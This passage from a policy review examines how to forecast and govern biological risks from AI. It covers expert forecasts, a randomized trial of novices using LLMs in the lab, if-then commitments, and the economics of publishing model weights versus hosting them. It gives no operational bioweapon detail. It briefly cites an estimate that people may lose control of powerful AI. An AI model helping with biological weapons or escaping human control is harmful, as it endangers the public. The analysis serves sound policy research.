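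A scan every six months is probably often enough for laboratory automation, which has advanced more slowly than some people expected, but it is too infrequent for LLMs. The biggest surprise of that April, Mythos's ability to find flaws in software, was also outside the scan's subject.

### Rehearsing a crisis

In a scenario exercise, participants decide how they would respond to invented events. For *Infinite Potential* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues at RAND ran the same scenario ten times with a total of 119 officials, analysts and specialists. In it, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. NTI (2025) ran a tabletop exercise on the misuse of AI and biology for senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference.

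These exercises show what people disagree about and what they would need in a crisis. Shenk and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI makes existing biological threats somewhat worse or changes them completely. The participants' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. That finding is useful even if the scenario never happens, because surveillance also detects natural outbreaks. But the exercise can't show how likely an AI-generated pandemic is, because the organisers wrote one into the script.

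RAND Europe and NTI held a workshop with about 25 experts alongside the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, the experts wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to specific, measurable signs of risk, and strongly supported agreeing in advance what to do when those signs appear. They still included scenario planning among their eight proposed actions, to strengthen preparedness.

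### Asking experts for numbers

Structured expert elicitation is a formal way of turning experts' judgements into probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a low value, a high value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then compare answers, discuss their reasons and answer again privately, and the organisers combine the final answers. Asking for a range as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

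Asking experts for estimates works best when they have past cases to reason from. Specialists in computer security have decades of records of breaches and software flaws. Biology has no equivalent, because the rate of attempted sophisticated modern attacks is "effectively zero", as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out. A careful procedure can correct some errors of judgement, but it can't supply the missing evidence. Some researchers are trying LLMs as simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists checking the LLMs' estimates against real outcomes as a key unresolved problem. It also notes that groups of human experts disagree so much that their estimates are an uncertain standard for judging the LLMs.

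The largest study of this kind on AI and biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), by Williams, Righetti and colleagues. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then asked how the estimates would change if LLMs reached various capabilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

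| Condition | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| LLMs match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| LLMs enable half of non-experts to make a particular virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on LLMs and compulsory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

If the risk stayed at 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade would be about 3%. At 1.5% it would be about 14%.

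The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the risk that LLMs had added in the virus-making scenario. The safeguards were screening, keeping the weights of the most advanced LLMs private, and protecting those LLMs against attempts to get round their refusals. The estimate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well screening would work alone. It also concerns LLMs, so it may not apply to specialised models whose weights are already public.

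The individual figures are rough. The median expert saw slightly more risk in a high test score than in LLMs enabling half of non-experts to make a virus, even though the latter is far more dangerous. The experts may have taken an early high score as a sign that much more progress would follow by 2028, or the difference may be noise.

The experts were also wrong about timing. Most expected LLMs to reach the stated capabilities between 2030 and 2040. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 could already match a top team of virologists on the test. Taken literally, the study then implied an annual risk of 1.5%, up from 0.3%.

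### What happened when beginners used LLMs

Active Site's trial was a rare chance to check forecasts of how much LLMs help with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Both worked without human guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

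Hong and colleagues mainly wanted to know how many people would finish three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The LLMs may still have helped a little. Participants who had them tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a substantial one is still possible. The trial also tested only beginners, so it doesn't show how much LLMs might help trained biologists.

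Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts that 27% of people with LLMs and 12% of people without them would finish. That would have been about 21 people with LLMs and nine without, but the actual numbers were four and five.

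The forecast for the group without LLMs may have been nearly right. If that group's true success rate was 12%, a trial of this size would still produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. Chance can't explain the error in the other forecast, because a true rate of 27% would almost never produce only four successes among 77 people.

Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 16% with LLMs and 8% without. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%. They seem mainly to have overestimated beginners rather than the effect of LLMs, perhaps because people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. Their medians imply that LLMs would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, close to Hong and colleagues' later estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and that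 one result isn't enough to settle whether forecasting skill is more useful than knowledge of the subject.

During the trial, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. The forecasters made a similar mistake, which suggests that people easily overrate an assistant they haven't had to rely on.

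How long the low success rate will last depends on why the beginners failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, more accurate written advice might not help them much. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that newer models gave more accurate advice, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date.

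After learning the results of Active Site's first trial, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7% of the LLM group would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range is surprisingly narrow, given how badly the same people had misjudged the first trial and how much LLMs improved in a year.

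### Forecasting capability and forecasting harm

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a wider test. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to make predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, discuss them in teams and try to persuade one another. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

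This table compares some of the tournament's results with those of the two biology studies. Each range runs between the superforecasters' median and the experts' median.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% to 8.6% chance | It did |
| LLMs matching a top team on the virology test | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
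| Beginners with LLMs finishing the laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 to $3.50 per kilogram | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 320,000 to 600,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |

In these cases, forecasters underestimated computers and overestimated technologies that depend on physical work. A plausible reason is that an AI company can run a written test thousands of times and train its next model to do better, while a person learning laboratory work has to wait for each experiment to finish. But five cases are too few to establish a rule, and cheap laboratory robots could change the pattern.

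A forecast of harm has to predict both how soon models will pass tests and how much they will help people in practice. Suppose that in 2024 somebody expected LLMs to pass the virology test in 2031 and then to more than double beginners' success in the laboratory. They would have predicted the pass six years too late and, as far as the trial can show, overestimated how much LLMs would help beginners. Whether they overestimated or underestimated the harm would depend on which error was bigger, how many people wanted to cause harm, and how well others could stop them.

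Respondents to the later survey seem to have seen only a loose connection between test scores and harm. Parry and colleagues asked them for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, although LLMs had by then passed the test that respondents to the earlier survey had expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people slightly different questions, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But people may overestimate how much a future event, such as a model passing a test, would change their minds.

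The disappointing trial result also changed the estimates only a little. Of the 65 respondents who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. For a hypothetical later trial in which 25% of people with LLMs succeeded and only 5% without them did, the median estimate was 0.7%. Respondents evidently thought that a fivefold improvement in laboratory skill would roughly double the risk of a large outbreak. This is plausible because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, but no data support the exact ratio.

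Estimates also varied widely around the median. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. A government might do almost nothing if it believed the low estimates, but might require licences for some models if it believed the high ones.

Experience is unlikely to settle the disagreement. Someone who considers annual epidemic risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely would need about 240 years without an epidemic to become 95% confident in the lower figure. Forecasters can check predictions about benchmarks within months and learn from their mistakes, but they get almost no such feedback about rare catastrophes.

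### How far ahead forecasts can be trusted

Nobody can wait centuries to test a forecast, so it would help to know whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones. So far, the tournament provides no way to tell. Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so a government can't identify the best short-term forecasters and adopt their view of the rest of the century. More questions will have answers in 2030, eight years after the tournament, but that is still a short time compared with the three or four decades scientists took to understand the damage done by refrigerator coolants.

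Combining forecasts helps, as the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasters, however, did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who predicts no disaster every year will be right until one happens, so a good average score is poor evidence that a forecaster can judge rare harms.

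Superforecasters and experts in biological risk also still disagreed widely about the most extreme outcome, human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster put the chance at 0.01% and the median biorisk expert at 1%. During the tournament, the superforecasters lowered their estimate by about a factor of ten, while the experts raised theirs slightly. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, so their median could easily have been different with another group. The organisers had also kept this question out of the team discussions because they feared participants would come up with dangerous ideas while explaining their answers.

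The forecasters disagreed even about whether to count only successful biological attacks in the past or also failed and suspected ones. Some doubted that a government would choose a weapon it can't aim, while others thought technology might remove that drawback.

Some of the experts' answers were also hard to reconcile. They saw a greater risk of catastrophe from engineered pathogens than the superforecasters did, but expected fewer biological attacks that kill more than 100,000 people. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the ways a catastrophe could happen, or that the experts were thinking of a route the questions didn't cover. Either explanation is a reason to ask forecasters how a harm would come about as well as how likely it is.

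Forecasters can also answer only the questions they are asked. The two surveys on LLMs covered large epidemics, and Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. Neither survey covered damage to science itself or to encryption.

### Deciding in advance what to do

An if-then commitment avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to predict when a capability will arrive. A developer or government chooses a warning sign, decides in advance how to respond if it appears, and watches for it. If the sign never appears, researchers won't have lost access to useful tools because of a mistaken forecast.

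In 2025, the National Academies recommended that the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute develop such a strategy for biology. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a University of Virginia essay, quotes the recommendation and explains its logic. If researchers collect a certain kind of dataset, officials should start watching for models that gain a particular capability from it. If such a model appears, they should watch for dangerous uses and assess the risk. The essay argues that officials can use the data as an early warning because a capable model needs a large amount of good data.

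RAND has since proposed a fuller version. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published on 8 December 2026, Berke, Haydon and colleagues set thresholds for hazardous capabilities of biological AI tools and match them with policy responses, including steps policymakers can take before the capabilities arrive. They found that no existing mechanism tied safeguards to specific advances in these technologies. Nearly two years after the National Academies' recommendation, the idea was still mostly a proposal. RAND's planned risk observatory could help by watching for the signs, but someone with authority would also have to agree to act on them.

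Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that voluntary safeguards are not enough and calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. There may still be time to agree on those triggers. In August, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quoted a RAND report's lead author as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

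If-then commitments still require some foresight, because whoever chooses the warning sign has to judge what it will mean. The virology test shows how difficult this is. If a government had promised in 2024 to impose strict controls once an LLM matched top virologists, it would have had to act by April 2025. That summer, beginners using LLMs of the same generation did no better on the core tasks than beginners without them. The government might have concluded that the test was a false alarm, although it could still have been a fair warning about what experts could do with the same models.

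A laboratory trial would be a better sign of practical help than a test score, but it takes much longer. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. One solution is to use both and match the response to the strength of the evidence. A high test score could lead to a laboratory trial and some inexpensive preparation, and a worrying trial result could lead to restrictions. Similarly, under the National Academies' proposal, a new dataset leads only to closer monitoring.

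Teran found that several experts saw a related problem with existing evaluations. Developers have taken many measurements without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, so nobody can say which results should lead to action. An if-then commitment requires developers to make that decision before they measure.

### When the trigger fails

The biggest limitation of if-then commitments is that someone has to think of the danger first, which is also true of lists of dangerous capabilities. If-then commitments therefore suit delayed harms that people already understand, such as those from a known capability that will become dangerous once LLM agents make it easy to use, but they are much less useful for harms that are hard to foresee. Horizon scans and scenario exercises can add dangers to the list, but only those their participants can imagine.

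Vague wording can also make a commitment ineffective. For example, the National Academies say that a model that could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate should prompt an assessment of the risk of weapons development. Researchers have used the Evo models to design viruses that infect bacteria, but it isn't clear whether those models would count, since the viruses are harmless to people and only about 6% of the designs worked. Unless officials settle such questions in advance, people who want to avoid the response can argue that the condition hasn't been met.

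Watching datasets can also miss dangerous capabilities. Teran reports that companies increasingly improve their models with private data and keep the best models for themselves, so officials might see neither the dataset nor the capability. Some experts Teran interviewed for the winter scan thought scientists already had all the data they needed and lacked only a model clever enough to connect it. If they are right, a dangerous capability could appear without any new dataset for officials to notice. Bloomfield and colleagues observed that some models gained capabilities from data more ordinary than expected, which also suggests this could happen.

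Even a well-chosen warning sign may appear too late for anyone to control the model. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, most severe for open weights. Hosting a model instead of releasing its weights also offers less protection once others build an open equivalent, as they did for AlphaFold 3 with Boltz-1. According to Teran, training Boltz-1 took only a quarter of the computing power used to train AlphaFold 3.

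For open models, then, the developer has to check for the sign before release, or the promised response has to work without changing the model, as stricter synthesis screening does. Checking before release would still miss abilities that depend on later work, as BindCraft's did.

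## How should benefits now be weighed against harms later?

Forecasters disagree by a factor of 200 or more about how likely a large human-caused outbreak is, and nobody will live long enough to see who was right. A developer with a finished model still has to decide whether to publish its weights. Some scientists think it should publish them unless somebody shows that they are dangerous, while others think it should withhold them until somebody shows that they are safe. The two camps disagree partly about facts, such as how many cures a restriction would delay, and partly about who has the burden of proof. Economists have studied a narrower question that matters to both camps, which is when it is worth waiting to learn more before taking an irreversible step.

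### Openness by default

In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) made the scientific case for openness to the US government. They are associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories whose members developed RoseTTAFold and RFdiffusion. They argued that researchers can't check published results without the model's code or weights, and that some advances, such as BindCraft, have depended on access to a model's inner workings.

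They also pointed out that a small research group may be unable to check who its users are. If a rule required such checks, the group might not release its model, and nobody would benefit from it. The same tools also help protect people from disease. South Korea and the United Kingdom, for example, approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on computationally designed proteins.

Some supporters of openness also favour controls. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize for protein design, and the geneticist George Church proposed in *Protein design meets biosecurity* (2024) that DNA makers record every sequence they synthesise, in archives that investigators would open only in an emergency. This would leave the software unrestricted and place the control at the point where a design becomes a physical object. The archives would mainly help after something had gone wrong, though they might also deter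 people who knew about them. They would work only if nearly every DNA maker took part.

Curtis and colleagues accept that some models may need restrictions. They want assessors to concentrate on the few most likely to confer dangerous abilities, and they want outside funding for any user checks that academic developers have to make. In their survey of the Rosetta community, opinions varied widely on whether safety ever justifies restricting a protein design tool. But most respondents doubted the safety reasons developers had given so far, and Google DeepMind's handling of AlphaFold 3 had reinforced their distrust.

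Openness by default is a presumption that evidence can overturn. It works reasonably well for dangers that a test can reveal. But if a harm is hard to foresee, there will be no evidence of it on the day of release, so the presumption will stand and the model will be released.

### Judging only what a release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure. An assessor identifies a threat, works out how serious it would be without open models, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the threat, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, was insufficient to establish the marginal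 risk. They were writing about general-purpose models, but Curtis and colleagues recommend the same procedure for biological models.

The procedure guards against restrictions that would greatly hinder researchers without preventing misuse. Its known weakness is that small added risks accumulate over many releases. A less obvious problem is that people tend to apply the test to risks but not to benefits. A model that matches what is already free online adds little risk, but it also adds little benefit. Suppose scientists gain 100 units a year from existing models and would gain 104 with a new one. The developer should weigh only the additional 4 units a year against the added risk. A developer that expects large new benefits but no material new risk, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3, has to explain why the model would help researchers more than attackers.

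### Precaution and capability limits

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992, an international agreement on the environment. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes its central idea, that where serious and irreversible damage threatens, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no excuse for putting off cost-effective prevention. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would closely fit that description, because the developer couldn't take them back, whereas a developer that wrongly withheld a model could still publish it later.

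The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that delay also does irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug. Because the principle includes the word "cost-effective", a government following it still has to compare costs, and the principle doesn't explain how. Gollier and colleagues call it "devoid of practical content", although they think it can serve as a basis for regulation.

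One way to make precaution more practical is to withhold weights only above a certain level of capability. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends this tiered approach for advanced general-purpose models. Developers would open a model only when they had credible evidence that its risks could be managed. Most small scientific models would presumably remain open under such a rule.

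The difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence of safety. A developer can show that a model fails at a particular task, but not that nobody will find a harmful use for it within ten years. Regulators would block every release if they demanded proof against unforeseen harms, but asking only about known dangers would do little about the harms that are hardest to anticipate.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post from 2025, tries to quantify this tradeoff for LLMs that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing the weights would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset this, open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than hosted versions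 of the same models would, which the post considers unlikely.

Yet the post concludes that releasing these models is probably worth it, although it does not campaign for release. It argues that open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both could reduce the chance that people later lose control of much more powerful AI systems. The post puts that chance at around 30%.

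These figures are rough, as the post acknowledges. The post assumes that open weights would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1%, and that such a pandemic would kill 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages 30,000 a year, so the estimate of 100,000 requires either a chance above 0.3% or some much deadlier pandemics. The conclusion also depends heavily on the 30% chance of losing control, and someone who put that chance at 1% would probably reach the opposite conclusion.

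The argument for release is also much weaker for protein and genome models, because researchers learn little about controlling a powerful general-purpose AI by studying them. If a biological AI tool were as dangerous as the LLMs in the post, withholding it would be the better choice by the post's figures. Few existing tools are known to be close to that dangerous, so this argument bears on how dangerous a model must be to justify withholding it and is not a reason to restrict most of today's models.

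### Lives lost to delay

Malaria kills about 610,000 people a year. If an open model made a vaccine available one month sooner, and that vaccine prevented a tenth of those deaths, the extra month would save about 5,000 lives. The harm from delaying or withholding a model is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

The benefits of releasing a model's weights should usually be compared with those of hosting the model on a server, and most malaria researchers could use a hosted model. Hosting would prevent only the work that needs the weights or exceeds the server's limits. Faster predictions also save lives only if the project was waiting for them. Getting a prediction a month earlier doesn't speed up a vaccine if the team would have spent that month waiting for money to run a clinical trial.

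Cures also tend to arrive late, as AlphaFold 2's record suggests. The choice is therefore often between uncertain benefits and uncertain harms that would both come in the 2030s, with some useful science in the meantime.

### Whether later harms should count for less

Economists normally give a harm less weight the later it occurs. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, use a discount rate of 4% a year in their example. At that rate, 100 deaths ten years from now would count as much as 68 deaths today, and 100 deaths fifty years from now as much as 14.

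It makes sense to discount money because a smaller sum invested today can grow to pay for later damage, and because people in the future may be richer and miss the money less. Neither reason applies well to deaths. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less merely because they are later, and it is hard to see why a death in 2045 should matter less than one in 2027. Another common reason for discounting is that the harm may never happen, but this counts the same uncertainty twice if the assessor has already multiplied the harm by its probability.

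By the time a delayed harm occurs, society may have better vaccines and faster detection, but it may also face more capable attackers. These are reasons to raise or lower the estimate of the harm, depending on the evidence. A fixed annual discount would give later harms less weight in either case.

An assessor should apply the same discount rate to late cures as to late harms. Over a decade or so, the choice of rate matters much less than the probabilities. A 4% annual rate reduces the weight of a harm ten years away by about a third, while informed people's estimates of the chance of an outbreak differ by a factor of hundreds.

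### When the most optimistic developer decides

The argument so far has concerned one careful developer, but several groups can often build much the same model, and it takes only one of them to publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many people can each take an action that affects everyone, whether it happens depends on the person with the most favourable view of it, and that view is likely to be too favourable.

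Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that ten developers each have their own version of it. Each studies the question carefully and honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is a good idea. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

CFG describes a possible case from 2025. Anthropic warned that its hosted model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons, while the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general capability tests. R1 may not have been as dangerous, since those tests don't measure the same thing as Anthropic's risk assessment, but nobody could settle the question before the weights were published.

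Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to the others' views, such as by following the majority. In the example, the chance that six or more of the ten developers make the same mistake is only about 1 in 7,000 if their mistakes are independent. Real developers' mistakes are not independent, because they read the same papers and face the same commercial pressure, so a vote would protect them less. A rule that let any one developer veto a release would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer would always decide.

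The unilateralist's curse is also a reason to be suspicious when a developer argues that someone else will release an equivalent model anyway. If every developer argues this, the reasoning is circular, because each justifies its own release by predicting the others'. A developer that expects to be overtaken could at least ask its rivals what they plan to do and why they have held back.

### What it is worth to wait

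Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains this with the example of a tract of wild land. The owner can preserve or develop the land, now or later, but can't undo development. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth in either state, but that will become clear by the later period.

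Let P and D stand for the later benefits of preserving and developing. An owner who preserves the land now and waits for the facts can choose the better use each time, and can expect to receive the average of the larger of the two. An owner who fixes the later plan today gets only the larger of the two averages. The difference is the option value:

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The option value is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. Suppose preservation is worth 0 and development is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or −8. Development is worth 1 on average, so an owner who had to commit today would choose it. An owner who could wait would develop only in the good case and average 5, so the option is worth 4. Waiting is better if it costs less than 4 in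 lost income.

Fisher stresses that the option is valuable only because the owner expects to learn something by waiting. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis similarly says that the decision rule requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* says that delay can also be worthwhile because the action itself may improve in the meantime. It warns, however, that a delay may miss a window of opportunity and that most actions are reversible to some degree.

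Gollier and colleagues showed that the prospect of learning more about a risk doesn't always favour caution. In their model, people consume something that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much has built up, as with carbon dioxide. They compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects research to reveal how bad the damage will be. That society has a reason to put off sacrifices, since it can cut back later if the findings are bad. But it also has a reason to cut back now, because its later consumption will depend on the findings, which exposes it to more risk in the future.

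Which effect is larger depends on people's attitudes to risk. The effect favouring early caution is larger only if people's prudence (how much extra they save when the future becomes riskier) is more than twice their absolute risk aversion (how much they dislike a gamble). In a standard model of preferences, prudence is (γ + 1)/x and absolute risk aversion is γ/x, where γ is relative risk aversion and x is consumption, so γ must be less than 1. Economists often use values of 1 or more, which do not meet this condition. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

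Deciding whether to release one model's weights resembles Fisher's land problem, because a developer either publishes them or doesn't. Setting the pace of releases is closer to the problem that Gollier and colleagues studied, since each release adds a little to a growing risk. The economic case for waiting is therefore clearer for a single model than for the field as a whole.

### A worked example

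Suppose a developer has a model that will be useful for ten years. If it publishes the weights now, science gains 10 units a year. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication at some point causes a single harm of 200 units. If the developer hosts the model instead, science gains only 6 units a year because some work needs the weights, but there is no harm.

Publishing now is worth 100 units of benefit minus an average harm of 20, which leaves 80. Hosting for all ten years is worth 60. The developer could also host the model for one year and then publish it, unless the year reveals that it is dangerous. Call the share of dangerous cases that the year reveals *d*. The first year brings 6 units, and then one of three things happens:

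- The model is safe (a 90% chance). The developer publishes it, and the remaining nine years bring 90 units.
- The model is dangerous and the developer finds out (a chance of 0.1*d*). It carries on hosting, which brings 54 units.
- The model is dangerous and the developer doesn't find out (a chance of 0.1(1 − *d*)). It publishes, and the result is 90 − 200 = −110 units.

The plan is therefore worth 6 + 0.9 × 90 + 0.1*d* × 54 − 0.1(1 − *d*) × 110, or 76 + 16.4*d*. This is more than 80 only if *d* is above about 0.24. The year of hosting loses 4 units for certain, and 16.4*d* is its option value. If the developer would learn nothing during the year, it is better to publish at once, even though publishing might be disastrous. Waiting is worth 92.4 and is easily the best plan if the developer would discover every danger during the year.

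Whether a year's wait can reveal a quarter of the dangers depends on how soon signs of them appear. Suppose these signs can appear at any time and take 20 years on average, the figure Acemoglu and Lensman use for the arrival of a disaster. One year would then reveal only about 5% of dangerous cases. The average would have to be less than about 3.6 years for the wait to be worthwhile.

Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because more benefits are lost each year. Hosting for *n* years before deciding is worth 80 − 4*n* + (16 + 0.4*n*)*d*, where *d* is the share of dangers that hosting reveals. For the wait to be worthwhile, three years of hosting would have to reveal 70% of the dangers, and four years 91%. Five years wouldn't be worthwhile even if hosting revealed every danger, because it would then be worth only 78.

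Waiting to publish is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime, and a short wait reveals least about delayed harms. A short trial therefore gives little protection against them. That isn't a reason to publish, but a developer worried about late harms has to use the evidence it already has to choose between publishing the model and hosting it long term.

### What would reverse the result

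The numbers are invented, and modest changes to them alter the best choice.

| What changes in the example | Publish now | Host for ten years | A one-year wait is best if it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 60 | More than 24% of dangers |
| The chance of danger is 2% | 96 | 60 | Never best |
| The chance of danger is 25% | 50 | 60 | More than 34% |
| The harm is 1,000 units | 0 | 60 | More than 66% |
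| Hosting brings 9 units a year | 80 | 90 | More than 58% |
| Withholding brings nothing at all | 80 | 0 | More than 91% |

Long-term hosting is better than immediate publication if the chance of danger is above 20%, the harm is above 400 units, or hosting brings more than 8 units a year. The last of these may be the easiest to influence. A developer can't do much about how dangerous biology is, but it can offer a server that accepts more kinds of requests or let researchers retrain the model through an API.

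The last row shows why hosting the model during the delay is much better than withholding it completely. Withholding it would produce no benefits that year, so the developer would need to find nearly every danger to justify the delay.

Discounting makes waiting look slightly worse. If the harm would come at the end of the tenth year and the developer discounts everything at 4% a year, the year of hosting has to reveal 36% of dangers instead of 24%.

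Waiting can also be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything from it, as long as somebody uses the time to make the world safer. Suppose that DNA makers improve their screening during the year, and the possible harm falls from 200 units to 100. Publishing after a year is then worth at least 86, even if nobody discovers any dangers in that time. Waiting would be worthwhile if the possible harm fell to anything below 160. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes this effect in its economic model, where delay gives people time to develop remedies such as vaccines or new laws.

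A rival could change the answer in the other direction. If another group is certain to publish an equivalent model in a year, the cautious developer gives up 4 units and prevents no harm, unless people use the warning to prepare. The example also assumes that hosting is perfectly safe. Hosting would be worth less if someone stole the weights or got past the server's checks.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

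The example leaves out how a year of hosting would reveal a danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger just by waiting. In their model, an economy can switch one sector at a time to a new technology that grows faster but may cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

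They illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and an average of 20 years before the disaster occurs. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. The more productive technology should spread more slowly because the possible damage grows with its abilities. By their formula, one year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous only from 20% to about 19%, and ten such years lower it to about 13%.

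The 40-year figure should not be applied to a protein model, because Acemoglu and Lensman describe a technology that lasts forever. Delaying such a technology by a few years loses little of its total benefit. A scientific AI model may be obsolete in five years, so a five-year delay could lose all of its benefit. They also caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and note that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their finding that companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear the full damage seems more likely to apply to scientific AI models, since a developer rarely bears the harm that strangers do with its model.

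Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms just by waiting. Some harms appear only when people use the technology, so slower adoption also means slower learning about them. Gans worked out how the chance to learn should change the speed of adoption, compared with a case where learning is impossible.

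| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Speed up | Optimists slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down, and pessimists don't change |

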